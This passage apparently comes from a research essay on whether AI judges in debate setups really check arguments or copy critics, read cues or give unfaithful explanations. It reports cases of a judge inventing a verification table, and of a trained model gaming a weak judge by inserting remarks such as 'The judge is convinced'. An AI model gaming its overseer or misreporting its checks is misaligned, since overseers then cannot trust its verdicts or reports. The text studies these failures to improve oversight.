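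In one programming problem, the judge checked the critic's claim with an input that, according to the paper, neither debater had tried. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, *s*. The proposed program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples supplied with the problem, filled in a table of ticks and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge derived it again and tried a tree with three nodes and a total of 3. The program was wrong because it did not reject this total, although the minimum for three nodes is 5.

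A gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler case. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0, and the critic identified that input as the problem. The judge wrote a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case, although the code contained no such case. It accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To measure how often the judge checked, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code. The rates below cover only correct verdicts, with ranges where the researchers used two formats. The last two columns show the error rates of the judge and critic in full debate.

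| Judge | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic | Judge's errors | Critic's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% | 19% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% | 22% | 24% |

The three judges that benefited from the critic nearly always appeared to check, while the other two checked much less once a critic was present. This fits the researchers' explanation, but it doesn't show that checking produced the correct verdicts. Copying would also explain why the three judges' error rates were so close to their critics'.

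A further experiment, which replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, raises the same doubt. The larger judge had a much higher macro-F1 on solutions alone, at 0.801 instead of 0.661, but with the critic's opening statement the two judges scored 0.847 and 0.846. A better reasoner should catch more of the critic's mistakes, so the nearly equal scores suggest that both judges may have copied the critic. However, the larger judge was the same model as the critic, so it may simply have missed the mistakes that the critic missed.

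The gpt-oss judge checked much less often when the critic was present, yet its macro-F1 hardly changed, so its written checks may have contributed little even without the critic. It also made fewer errors than the critic, and 92% of its verdicts were the same with and without debate, so it seems to have disregarded the critic more than deferred to it. A judge that treats a critique as testimony can therefore either accept it or ignore it, and a tester should measure the two separately.

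The checking rates depend on how a single language model labelled the transcripts, and no human checked its labels. For the programming judges, each rate comes from only 51 to 89 transcripts. The large drops are unlikely to be noise, but a reviewer could still mistake a convincing table for a real check. Besides randomising whether the critic is right, a tester could compare how well the judge does with full critiques and with only "agree" or "disagree". If it did equally well with both, it would not have needed the critic's reasons.

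### What a judge's explanation can show

A judge's written explanation may have had no part in its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers after adding false labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. When the dates on answers to factual questions were swapped, how often GPT-4o chose the first answer changed by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. The change was 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku when it judged creative writing, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) also found that judges rarely acknowledged labels that had changed their verdicts.

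A judge could mention a label in its explanations and still be influenced by it. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations for factual questions, yet swapping the dates still moved its choices by 32 points. Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment required models to give the chosen answer before the reason, so if a model followed this order, its explanation came too late to influence its choice.

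Having a judge write its reasoning before its verdict doesn't guarantee that the reasoning led to the verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a simple classifier can often predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model writes any reasoning. The researchers then altered those activations to push models towards wrong answers, and the models wrote reasoning for those answers, sometimes with invented premises and sometimes with conclusions that didn't follow. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge could do the same.

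An explanation can also change when the verdict does not. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, kept pairs of summaries fixed while changing labels that said whether a language model or an older system had written them. They measured changes in the judge's ranking and explanation, and found that explanations often shifted to fit the labels. If a false label changes the explanation while the texts and the verdict stay the same, the explanation is not a reliable account of what the judge found in the texts.

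Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect by making the judge write notes that cited the source, lock them, score the summaries from the notes alone, and then rank the summaries. This suggests a better use of written reasoning, which is to pass the notes to a separate judge that sees nothing else, so that the final verdict has to depend on them. The notes may still contain errors or biases, but the tester can alter one note and check whether the verdict changes as it should.

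An explanation that omits an influence isn't necessarily false, since a short explanation has to leave things out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also warns that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, so counting mentions can understate or overstate a hint's influence. The paper's automated grader, which checked whether a model had acknowledged a hint's influence, agreed with people in 80 of 100 cases.

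Asking for written reasoning doesn't reliably improve verdicts either. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared judges that reasoned in writing before answering with judges that gave only an answer. Written reasoning tended to reduce accuracy or make no significant difference. They suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may lead it to disregard better arguments from the stronger models. If so, a judge could become more accurate by reasoning less and deferring more.

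*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports more favourable results for written reasoning. Removing the reasoning made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while a few stronger models, including DeepSeek-V3, were stable or slightly better without it. But consistent judgments can still be wrong, and a judge that always copies its witness can be perfectly consistent.

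Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, across 41 judges, altering activations began to change verdicts a little over halfway through the network's layers. The verdict could be read from the activations only in later layers. Such experiments don't rely on what the judge writes. So far they show where in the network a verdict forms, but that could be the same place whether the judge checked an argument or noticed a hedge.

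### Changing the subject and the witness

A judge that has learned to recognise one witness's habits may fail with another. The tester should therefore develop the test on some subjects and witnesses and reserve others for a final trial. The reserved witnesses should differ from the first in ways that affect their style, such as developer and training, and the reserved subjects should also be too hard for the judge to handle alone. If the judge still separates sound arguments from flawed ones without adjustment, it is probably using something more general than one model's mannerisms.

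A judge could pass this test by relying on a cue that many models share. For example, if most models write less fluently when defending a falsehood, changing the witness won't remove that cue. A judge that reasons well could also fail, for instance if it can follow arithmetic but lacks the vocabulary to follow an argument about surgery. Asking it to locate errors in both subjects helps to show whether it lacks reasoning ability or background knowledge.

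A harder test is to train the witness to win the judge's approval. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge. When this judge saw only the trained model's solutions, the model learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Such remarks have no mathematical content, so they should not affect a judge that checks the working.

With a critic, the weaker judge's verdicts were less reliable than the standard judge's. When the trained model could reply to the critic, its accuracy on held-out problems rose almost to the level it reached with the standard judge and no reply. Replies therefore seem to have mattered more here than in the code-and-logic study, where nobody trained the arguing models against the judge. But even with replies, the weaker judge's verdicts became less reliable during training, about as fast as the standard judge's did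 without them, and a single test before training would not have shown this decline.

### Whether correct verdicts are enough

These tests require much more work than measuring accuracy, and they may not be necessary. One could require only that a judge's verdicts be accurate with every witness its users expect, whether the judge reasons, recalls or reads cues. We trust many instruments and human experts because of their records, often without a good explanation of how they get their results.

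Evidence about how a judge reaches its verdict is also weaker than it looks, because explanations can leave out what moved the verdict. Apparent checking can also make verdicts less accurate. In the code-and-logic study, the original prompt told judges to verify solutions independently and to be sceptical of the proposer's defence. Removing such instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 on solutions alone from 0.661 to 0.746. In one debate under the original prompt, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overlooked the line that prevented a bug and wrongly concluded that the program had it. A user who needs correct verdicts would do better with a judge that reads cues reliably than with one that reasons this badly.

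The case for requiring evidence about the judge's process is that no list of expected witnesses will stay complete. Developers release new models, and training changes existing ones in whatever direction the judge rewards. A cue can stop working once a witness learns to imitate it. Recchia and colleagues argue that if we don't know what errors a judge has identified, we can't be as confident that its success will carry over to other problems. If a judge locates a false step, we have some reason to expect it to find the same mistake when a different witness makes it in a different style.

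A judge that reasons can still be wrong, since a strong witness may produce a flawed argument that the judge can't follow. Testing only the verdicts is probably enough when the witness is a fixed model, the questions resemble the test questions, and someone keeps checking a sample. It is not enough when the judge's verdicts are used to train the witness, or when the witness may be trying to deceive the judge. In those cases, the tester should look for evidence of how the judge reaches its verdicts, preferably by changing the argument and observing the verdict, since a judge's own account of its reasoning is unreliable.

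The table lists what a tester could conclude from each pattern of results. A judge may show different patterns in different subjects, and each conclusion applies only to questions and witnesses like those in the test.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gives the witness's answer equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, and much more often than it gives that answer unaided | Copying | Too few errors by the witness to reveal a difference |
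| The judge accepts shared errors as often as shared correct answers, and rejects right answers that differ from the witness's | Matching | A measure of resemblance that misses paraphrases |
| The judge rejects the witness's errors on questions it can answer alone, but follows right and wrong witnesses equally on the rest | Answer-or-defer | Questions in the wrong group because of too few unaided runs |
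| On questions it can't answer alone, the judge follows right witnesses more often, but the difference disappears when the tester equalises style or changes the witness, and the judge can't locate false steps | Cue reading | A new subject or format that the judge can't follow |
| The difference survives equalised style, new subjects and new witnesses, and disappears when the tester removes the argument. The judge also benefits from arguments with hidden conclusions, and locates false steps without objecting to sound ones | Reasoning | A cue common to all the witnesses, or a familiar type of error that the judge recognises without checking |
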